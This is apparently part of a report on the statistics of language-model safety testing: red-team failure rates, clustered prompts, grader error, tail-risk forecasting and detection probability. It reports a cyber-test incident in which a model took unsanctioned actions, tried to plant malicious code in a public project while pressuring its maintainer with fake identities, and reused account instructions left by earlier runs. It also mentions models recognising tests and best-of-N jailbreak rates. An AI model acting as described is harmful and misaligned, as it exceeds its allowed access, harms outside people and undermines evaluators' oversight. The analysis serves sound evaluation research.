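A clean run gives no information about ρ, because every prompt gave the same result and there is no variation to divide into differences within and between families. Kaur's proposed reporting template has an entry for the correlation, "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". After a clean run only the upper bound is possible, and without other evidence that bound is 1. The other evidence has to come from a run with failures, such as a test of an earlier model on the same families.

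Suppose the earlier model failed on 26 of the 520 prompts, or 5 percent, and that the failures fell in just six families, with 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 failures. The analyst takes every pair of prompts from the same family and counts the pairs in which both failed. Each family of ten contains 45 pairs, so there are 2,340 in all. In 60 of them, or 2.56 percent, both prompts failed. If failures were unrelated, the share would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The correlation is

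ρ = (share of pairs that both fail − p²) / [p × (1 − p)]

This gives (0.0256 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.49. If the new model's failures cluster in the same way, the absence of failures in its test supports an upper bound of about 2 percent on its failure rate.

That estimate comes from six families, and it falls to 0.37 without the worst one. The new model's failures may also cluster more tightly than the old model's, particularly if the developer has fixed the scattered failures but left one trick that always works. A careful safety case would show the bound at several correlations, including 1.

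The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for families automatically. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then measured how clustered the prompts were, on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means tight clusters. Attack sets from Garak, an open-source tool for probing language models, scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and sets from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, between 0.61 and 0.66. When they fitted a model with clusters to four of the Garak sets, they found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

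Their model gives every prompt in a cluster the same success rate and averages the clusters equally, so a trick with 50 versions counts no more than a trick with two. This can change how two models compare. For one type of attack, the plain average success rate was 31 percent against a small model called Mamba and 21 percent against another called Pythia. After the correction, the rates were 26 and 24 percent. When people assigned the clusters by hand, the rates were 20 and 23 percent, which reverses the order of the two models.

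For that attack on Mamba, the correction also narrowed the interval, from 22–40 percent to 24–28 percent, although allowing for dependence normally widens an interval. The narrower interval covers the average over clusters already in the benchmark. It doesn't account for tricks missing from the benchmark, which a safety case normally needs to do because attackers will invent new ones.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

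Other recent methods differ in which source of variation they treat as uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as a statistical experiment and corrects the variance for clustered questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with HiBayES, which fits a multilevel model in which questions, tasks and larger groupings each have their own variation and share information. When a run has no failures, the observed variance is zero, so multiplying it by a correction still gives an error bar of zero, whereas a multilevel model gives a positive bound.

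With few or no failures, though, much of that bound comes from the prior, the distribution of failure rates that the analyst assumes before seeing any results. In their comparison runs, Llewellyn and colleagues sent each prompt 25 times. In one version of the analysis, they gave every prompt a separate uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. For one attack set with an observed success rate of about 4 percent, that version estimated 7 percent, because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding two trials per prompt, one of them a successful attack. With one response per prompt and no successful attacks, the same prior would give an estimate of 33 percent.

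*Don't Pass@k* (2025) and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) address a different uncertainty, that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Both estimate a separate success rate for each prompt from repeated responses and carry the uncertainty in those rates into the overall score. The sequential method also chooses which prompt to sample next, and it needed fewer samples than a method that spreads them evenly across prompts. These methods suit a claim about a fixed list of prompts. Repeating each prompt 1,000 times would give an almost exact score for that list but no new information about prompts outside it.

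### What counts as one trial

The Claude 2 card from 2023 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. The interval for the failure rate depends on whether each prompt or each response counts as a trial. Counting each prompt as one trial, Kaur gives an exact two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent, with 2.5 percent in each tail.

A developer could get a better-looking binomial interval by using the 1,640 responses as the trials. It would be 0.07 to 0.62 percent if four of them were harmful, and 0.75 to 1.9 percent if 20 were. But in the second case the five responses to each prompt always agree, so there are only 328 independent trials, and the wider interval for prompts is the right one for both prompts and responses.

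Counting a task as failed if any attempt at it fails also makes the count rise with the number of attempts. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave when evidence is missing, therefore reports both the share of its 300 tasks with any unsafe action and the average share of unsafe attempts within a task. The number of completed test conditions ranged from 1,147 to 3,060 per model, or roughly four to ten per task. A model with ten attempts per task will tend to look worse on the first rate than one with four, even if it is no more dangerous.

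Deciding what counts as one trial is harder when each test is a long run by an autonomous agent. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

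Nine of 43 is 21 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 10 to 36 percent. The interval applies to further runs of Mythos 5 on that challenge under the same unusual conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. Some runs had a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The exercise also used two simulated networks, an old one and a new one, so the 21 percent is an average over the mix of networks and prompts that AISI ran. AISI declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

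The runs were not independent either. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. An unsanctioned action in one run therefore made another more likely in the next. An analyst with the transcripts could separate the runs that found this material from those that didn't. Without that split, the interval could be far too narrow. If the 43 runs formed a single group with a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 5.2, and the runs would provide about as much information about a fresh repeat of the exercise as eight independent runs.

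AISI later measured a rate on a broader set of tasks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, ran Mythos 5 five times on each of 100 simulated hacking scenarios. The model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs. That is far above the interval of 10 to 36 percent, even though the event is narrower than "any unsanctioned action". Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge, which may have pushed the model towards illegitimate routes.

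eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30 percent. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs. The two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ about a hundredfold because the tests counted different events in different situations. A reader could not have foreseen that gap from a confidence interval computed from either test. A safety case that quotes such a rate has to state the event and the population it applies to.

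In AISI's scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues also saw no delivery of malicious code in 300 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 or in 500 runs of GPT-5.5. If each run is an independent trial, the upper bounds on the failure rate are 1.0 and 0.6 percent. If repeated runs of a scenario always end the same way, each model has only 100 independent trials, one per scenario, and the bound for both is 3 percent. The effective number of trials may be lower still, because one automated pipeline wrote all the scenarios and could have left the same blind spot in each. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising the test, a problem covered by the check on whether a test would catch a dangerous model.

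In a smaller experiment, the same team replayed the original run from just before the attack, after adding statements that the maintainer was a real person and a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. The exact interval for the attack rate is 2.5 to 31 percent, but it applies only to continuations of that run. For a claim about how the model responds to such instructions in general, the 25 replays count as roughly one trial because they all start from the same incident.

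### The scoring rule

All of these counts depend on a person or program deciding which responses are failures. Kaur points out that a stricter judge who flags borderline responses will produce a higher failure rate for the same model. A safety case should therefore state the scoring rule, because the rate depends on both the rule and the model.

Graders also make mistakes in applying it. If a grader flags a share s of the truly harmful responses and a share f of the harmless ones, then

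observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for the true rate gives p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f). The two errors matter in different situations. When failures are rare, false alarms can dominate the count. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses will report about five failures in 520 from a model that never fails. When the sheet is clean, the misses matter. A grader that catches 80 percent of harmful responses raises the upper bound from 0.57 to 0.72 percent, because the true rate could be higher by a factor of 1/0.8 without changing the result.

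The 80 percent detection rate also needs evidence. Suppose the team gives the grader 50 responses that people have labelled as harmful, and the grader catches 40. The exact interval for its detection rate is 66 to 90 percent, and using the lower end raises the bound to 0.87 percent. Confidence in that bound is at least 92.5 percent instead of 95, because either estimate could be wrong.

This correction assumes that the grader's misses are random. AI graders in particular may miss whole categories, such as requests in a language they read badly, and then the tester learns nothing about that category, however many prompts it contains. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 both to run the simulated scenarios and to classify what the tested models did, so any blind spot in that model could affect both the scenarios and the scores. Having people label a random sample of the transcripts,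 including those the grader passed, would show how serious this problem is.

A count can also be wrong because the tester never looked at some trials. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

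Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the last. The rate fell because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no internet access and so could not have caused an incident, not because the models became safer. Neither figure is a good estimate of a failure rate. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and each involved a misconfiguration that connected the model to the open internet. For a claim about misconfigured evaluations, the number of such evaluations would be a better denominator than the number of transcripts.

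### What a clean benchmark can establish

An upper bound shows which failure rates the data rule out, but a reviewer also wants to know how far a clean sheet should change an opinion. Kaur answers this with the likelihood ratio for zero failures. A dangerous model has a failure rate p, and a safe model has a smaller rate r × p. For n independent prompts,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n

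Kaur sets r at 0.5 because a 50 percent reduction is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, which would lower a reviewer's probability of danger from 50 percent to about 43 percent.

The same formula shows when a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) is too small to help. Suppose a result counts as informative only if the likelihood ratio is τ or lower, and that nobody can run more than N prompts. The lowest dangerous rate at which a clean sheet is informative is then approximately

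−ln(τ) / [N × (1 − r)]

If τ is 0.5, so that the result must at least halve the odds of danger, and N is 100,000, the rate is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that below this rate, a clean result on any feasible benchmark cannot certify safety. Kaur bases τ on how bad each kind of error is, so a regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should set τ at 0.01.

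The choice of r needs testing. A model that fails half as often as a dangerous one may still be dangerous, and many safety cases claim something much stronger, that the model practically never does the harmful thing. With a safe rate near zero, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)^n. Recomputing gives these figures:

| Dangerous rate | Ratio for 0 in 520, safe rate half | Ratio for 0 in 520, safe rate near zero | Clean prompts for a ratio of 0.1, safe rate half | Clean prompts for a ratio of 0.1, safe rate near zero |
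|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.005 | 458 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.59 | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 46,049 | 23,025 |

Using the near-zero safe rate halves both the number of prompts a tester needs and the lowest informative rate, which falls to 0.7 in 100,000. No choice of safe rate could reduce them further, so Kaur's main conclusion about rare harms still holds.

Kaur's reading of a single failure, however, does not hold. If a dangerous model fails 1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.5 percent, one failure in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, so it counts as evidence of *safety*. One failure is closer to the two or three expected from the safe model than to the roughly five expected from the dangerous one. If the safe rate is one in a million, the ratio is about 54, and the same failure is strong evidence of danger. A safety case that uses this method has to state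 the safe rate, or readers can't tell whether a failure is evidence of safety or danger.

Dependence between prompts weakens the evidence more than either choice of r does. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 percent, the safe rate is near zero, and the 520 prompts are again 52 families that pass or fail together. The likelihood ratio for a result with no failures then rises about a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.59, which makes that result much weaker evidence of safety.

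It also changes what the limit of 100,000 prompts means, because the practical limit is probably the supply of different attacks. Running and grading prompts is becoming cheap, and Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of its widest search. With ten million independent prompts, Kaur's formula would put the lowest informative rate at about one in seven million. But it is hard to write ten million prompts that don't reuse the same few thousand tricks.

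Kaur also audited eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. None is large enough for a harm rate of 0.1 percent. A model with that rate would have a 12 percent chance of showing no failures even on the largest suite. The suites are worse at comparing two models. None has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

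Kaur assumed the harm rates and treated the prompts as independent, so the suites differ only in size in these calculations. The audit also puts different kinds of test on one scale. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are safe requests, meant to reveal models that refuse too much, so passing all of them would not show how a model handles harmful requests. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges these differences. The results are best read as a guide to how many prompts a claim needs.

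For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1 percent of benchmark prompts and a safe model to 0.05 percent, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match that ratio. The trial unit is the campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial.

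Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies can sell skilled attack campaigns. The affiliation matters mainly for the recommendation, since readers can check the arithmetic. The 90 and 10 percent figures are invented for illustration. A developer who relies on the argument would have to measure the first on models known to be dangerous and the second on models known to be safe.

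## Checking forecasts from few attempts to many

A failure rate measured on a few hundred prompts is based on far fewer attempts than a deployed model will face. The model may receive millions of prompts a day, and an attacker can try again after a refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a failure rate of one in a million. This model would fail once a day on average, and at least once on 63 percent of days, but a test of 520 prompts would almost certainly find no failures. Developers can seldom test at the scale of deployment, so they extrapolate, and each way of extrapolating adds an assumption to the likelihood model.

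### The constant-rate formula

If every attempt has the same probability p of getting a harmful response, and attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 1 percent of prompts on the first try. With model A, every prompt has a 1 percent chance of working on each try, so an attacker who repeats any prompt 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response. With model B, 1 percent of prompts always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who repeats a random prompt 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish the two models.

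The difference matters only when the same prompt is repeated. If 100 users each send a different prompt, drawn at random, the probability of at least one harmful response is 63 percent for both models, because only the average rate matters in that case, as in the binomial bound.

Assuming that a refused prompt will always be refused understates the risk from model A. It puts the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 attempts at 1 percent, when the correct figure is 63 percent. Applying the constant-rate formula to model B overstates the risk from repeating a prompt. But once an attacker has found a prompt that works on B, the same formula understates the risk, because it predicts one harmful response in the next 100 uses of that prompt when B would give 100.

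Real models fall between having the same rate of harmful responses on every query and having a fixed outcome for each query. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the queries. After 10,000 random samples per query, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent. That figure would have been practically 100 percent if every sample had had a 1.6 percent chance of being harmful, and 1.6 percent if each query's outcome had been fixed.

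Repeated sampling also increases the chance of a grading error. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per query it would flag at least one response for about 63 percent of queries, even if the model never failed. A forecast for many attempts therefore needs a grader with a much lower false-alarm rate than a one-shot test does, or a person to check the flagged responses.

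### How a spread of rates produces a power law

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of this probability over many prompts falls much more slowly. Earlier experiments had found roughly a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

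After k attempts, nearly all the prompts with success rates well above 1/k have worked at least once. The prompts that have not worked mostly have rates below about 1/k, so the curve depends on how many prompts have rates that low. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), the share of prompts with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−a), a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this shape near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. The beta distribution, used earlier for families of prompts, has this shape.

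The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen prompt succeeds at least once when repeated. All three columns have the same one-shot rate. The spread in the third column follows a beta distribution with a = 0.3 and b = 29.7.

| Attempts | Every prompt works 1% of the time | Rates spread between prompts | 1% of prompts always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
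| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1% |

Success rates do not always follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was jailbroken on all 159 harmful prompts within the sampling budget. With no very resistant prompts, its success rate rose faster than a power law. They also suspect that power laws are common in published results partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty and researchers prefer to report striking patterns.

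The forecast depends most on rates near zero, which a test measures least accurately. In the third column, 64 percent of prompts remain unbroken after 100 attempts. If all of those had a rate of zero, the share broken would stay at 36 percent even after 10,000 attempts. If they all had a rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 attempts would break practically every one, although each would have a 90 percent chance of remaining unbroken after the first 100. The beta curve's forecast of 83 percent therefore depends on its assumed shape near zero as well as on the data.

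That shape has worked well over short distances. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a beta distribution to 100 attempts on each of 159 queries and forecast the success rate after 1,000. They start from the success rate already observed after n attempts and extend it to N:

forecast = 1 − (1 − observed rate) × (n/N)^a

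If 40 percent of queries have worked after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 is 70 percent. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader, the beta forecasts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler approach, which puts each query's observed rate into the constant-rate formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It was exact in one case and too low in the other 11, because it assigns a rate of zero to any query that resisted all 100 attempts. The beta forecasts were also too low more often than too high, by six points at worst.

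Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but better by 15 attempts. A safety case that tests only the method with the highest success rate on a single attempt may miss the one a persistent attacker would choose.

### Extreme-value forecasts

With millions of different queries, most of the risk may come from a few that never appeared in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of them will be. Their method has five steps:

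1. Draw a sample of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

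The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions become nearly straight on this kind of plot. Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top query in 1,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 and −1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. If the line had instead given 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the top query in 1,000, the forecast would be 0.3 percent. The line is fitted to only ten points, so chance variation in the sample could easily cause a change of that size.

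Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could compute it without sampling responses. The method's straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. An alternative method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the scores, averaged 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal forecasts.

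They also report that 72 percent of the straight-line forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders on average. A safety case that quotes only the 72 percent would hide these large misses. In a smaller test that sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

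All these tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the larger set of queries always came from the same source as the smaller one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

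Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts. Random noise in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of input that is missing from the sample makes it too low, and fitting a better curve can't fix that, because the common inputs may carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer who did this would still need to check the forecast on kinds of input that the fine-tuning never used.

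### Importance sampling

A tester can avoid some of this extrapolation with importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives it one time in ten. Each occurrence in the altered model's samples then has a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two rates. In 500 samples from the altered model, the tester sees about 50 occurrences. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would probably have seen none. Angell and colleagues report estimates of this order from 500 samples, and say the method needs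 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

The correction works only for failures that the altered model produces in the test. Suppose the original model also fails in another way, nine times in 10,000, and the altered model fails that way only once in 100,000. The original model's total failure rate is then one in 1,000. In 99.5 percent of tests, the 500 samples will miss the other failure, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining tests, one occurrence with a weight of 90 will push the estimate to about 18 percent. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel on average over many tests, but that doesn't help much if a developer runs the test only once.

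In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) observed this problem in code-writing tasks. They took a model fine-tuned to write secure code and reversed the effect of the fine-tuning until insecure code became common. They then used one batch of responses to estimate the original model's failure rate in two ways, by reweighting and by extending the trend in the failure rate back to the original model. The trend estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 targets, at rates down to about one in 100,000. For one target whose usual failures never appeared in the batch, reweighting gave about 1 percent of the true rate, while the trend estimate was 31 percent too high.

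The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. For another target, the trend estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and the reweighted estimate about a twenty-fifth. The two estimates differed by only about a factor of three, but both made the model look safer than the direct count did.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of even rarer events, down to one in a billion. They used two small models and events whose true probability they could establish independently. These methods need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's responses. They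 break a rare event into stages of increasing severity, so that one in a million becomes, for example, six successive steps of one in ten. Their probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

Most importance-sampling estimates are similarly limited because they apply to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tiny rate for one wording is therefore little evidence about other wordings of the same request, and a claim about deployment also needs a sample of the wordings that people use.

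### Testing the forecast

The most useful check is to forecast a result the developer already has. If the test made 1,000 attempts per prompt, the analyst can fit the curve to the first 100, forecast the result for 1,000 and compare it with the actual result. The safety case should state the range of attempts this check covered. A successful forecast from 100 to 1,000 attempts tests the fit over one order of magnitude, while a claim about a million attempts extends three orders of magnitude further.

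Which prompts the analyst holds out matters as much as how many. Angell and colleagues made 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, split the resulting 7,725 prompts at random into a smaller and a larger part, and used the smaller part to forecast the worst-case risk in the larger one accurately. But a random split almost certainly leaves rewordings of every query in both parts, so the check covers new wordings but not new requests. Holding out whole families of prompts would be a harder test and closer to the failure that Schwarzer and Niekum found.

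The analyst should also fit rival curves and report all their forecasts. For repeated attempts, at least one curve should allow for prompts that never work. Jones and colleagues compared their two tails on another quantity, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The average error was a factor of about six with the straight-line tail and about 4,500 with the log-normal. If plausible curves disagree that much and the held-out data can't separate them, the analyst has to base the safety case on the most pessimistic curve or make a smaller claim.

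A good statistical fit does not show that an estimate of the tail is reliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared the tails of toxicity scores from a model with and without added noise. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the tails differed greatly in shape, and the fits passed the standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller. The pilot used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use to fit their line. Zhou recommends fixing the sample size in advance and checking that the result holds when the cut-off for the tail changes. An analyst using the straight-line method can refit the line with the top 20 or 50 scores and see how much the forecast changes.

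An analyst who uses importance sampling should report how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights, and repeat the test with a model altered in a different way. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends using part of the budget for ordinary samples, which protects the estimate if the tester has looked for failures in the wrong place.

### What no fitted tail covers

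Every method here assumes that later attempts come from the same population as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes approach breaks this assumption, and may be far more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Even 1,000 automated attempts therefore do not replace a skilled team's campaign as a test against such attackers.

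A new attack method can raise the success rate of thousands of prompts on the same day. Attempts made with older methods give no information about when this will happen or how large the jump will be. Changes to the system have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues point out that their fitted values apply only to one set of queries and one combination of attacker, model and grader. A new model version, a different system prompt or access to a new tool requires a new fit, so the forecast should specify the system version and the attack methods it covers.

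The safety case needs to state the risk from new methods separately because, like doubt about the likelihood model, it can easily be the largest part of the total risk. If a fitted tail gives a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a successful attack by known methods, and a reviewer estimates a 5 percent chance that someone will find a new method that works, the total is about 5 percent, however well the tail fits.

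## Checking the chance that a test would catch a dangerous model

Red-team rates and forecasts both begin with a count of harmful responses. A safety case also relies on verdicts about the whole model: an audit found no hidden objective, a capability test found no dangerous skill, or a trial found that novices with the model did no better than novices without it. Such a verdict lowers the probability of danger only to the extent that the test was likely to catch a dangerous model. The chance that a test would catch one is called its detection probability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models on which they could measure this chance, but almost none report the result.

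### What a pass is worth

Let d be the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags a safe model. Then

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

likelihood ratio of a flag = d / f

Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and safe models pass the test 95 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, 10 of them also pass, so 1.2 percent of the 865 passing models are dangerous. If the test catches only 20 percent, 80 dangerous models pass, and they make up 8.6 percent of the 935 passing models. In both cases, the developer of a passing model would report that the evaluation found nothing.

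| Detection probability | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as the false-alarm rate) | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 69% |

Raising the detection probability, d, from 90 to 99 percent makes a pass reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by a further factor of ten, but barely changes how much a flag raises them. A pass can't multiply those odds by less than 1 − d, so a developer who wants one test to cut them a hundredfold needs a detection probability of at least 99 percent.

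The false-alarm rate, by contrast, mainly affects the chance of danger after a flag. If it rises from 5 to 20 percent in the example with 90 percent detection, that chance drops from 67 to 33 percent, while the chance after a pass rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 percent. False alarms still matter when a developer reports a pass, because a tester can reach any detection probability by flagging more models. A test that flags every model catches all the dangerous ones but provides no information.

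Kaur compares two invented red-team procedures. The first has a 90 percent chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance against a safe one, so a failed campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold. The second has the same 90 percent chance against a dangerous model but an 85 percent chance against a safe one, so a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. Even five independent failures of the second procedure cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failure of the first. An attack success rate gives only the 90 percent, so a reader can't use it to tell the two procedures apart.

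The second procedure is worse than that comparison suggests, because a safe model would withstand all five campaigns only about once in 13,000 tries. The team would nearly always break the model whether it was safe or not, and a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.85, or 1.06.

Kaur considers the false-alarm rate harder to measure than the detection probability, and suggests using an upper bound where it is unknown. An upper bound is cautious when the model passes the test, because it understates the reassurance. When the test flags the model, it understates the danger, so a reviewer should use a low estimate of the false-alarm rate instead.

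### How engineers measure detection of cracks

Engineers have the same problem when an inspector examines an aircraft part and reports no crack. To find out how reliable such a report is, they give inspectors a set of parts, some with known cracks and some with none, without saying which are which. The cracked parts are positive controls, and the uncracked ones measure false alarms. The result applies to the whole procedure, including the instrument, the instructions and the inspectors.

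A single percentage would mean little, because inspectors find long cracks more easily than short ones. Engineers therefore fit a probability-of-detection curve. A common form is

probability of detection = 1 / [1 + (h / a)^β]

where a is the length of the crack, h is the length that inspectors find half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. With h at 1 mm and β at 3.17, inspectors find 10 percent of cracks of 0.5 mm, 50 percent at 1 mm, 90 percent at 2 mm and 99 percent at 4 mm. From such a curve, engineers usually take the length at which they have 95 percent confidence of at least 90 percent detection. They then assume that a part which has passed inspection may still contain a crack of that length, and schedule the next inspection before it could grow to a dangerous size.

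A quicker check uses cracks of one size. If inspectors find 29 out of 29, engineers accept with 95 percent confidence that the detection probability is at least 90 percent, because a procedure with exactly 90 percent detection would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 0.047. The same calculation applies to a red team that finds no harmful responses, with a missed crack in place of a harmful response. If the inspectors miss one crack, the set has to contain 46 to support the same claim. Showing 99 percent detection with the same confidence takes 299 cracks without a miss.

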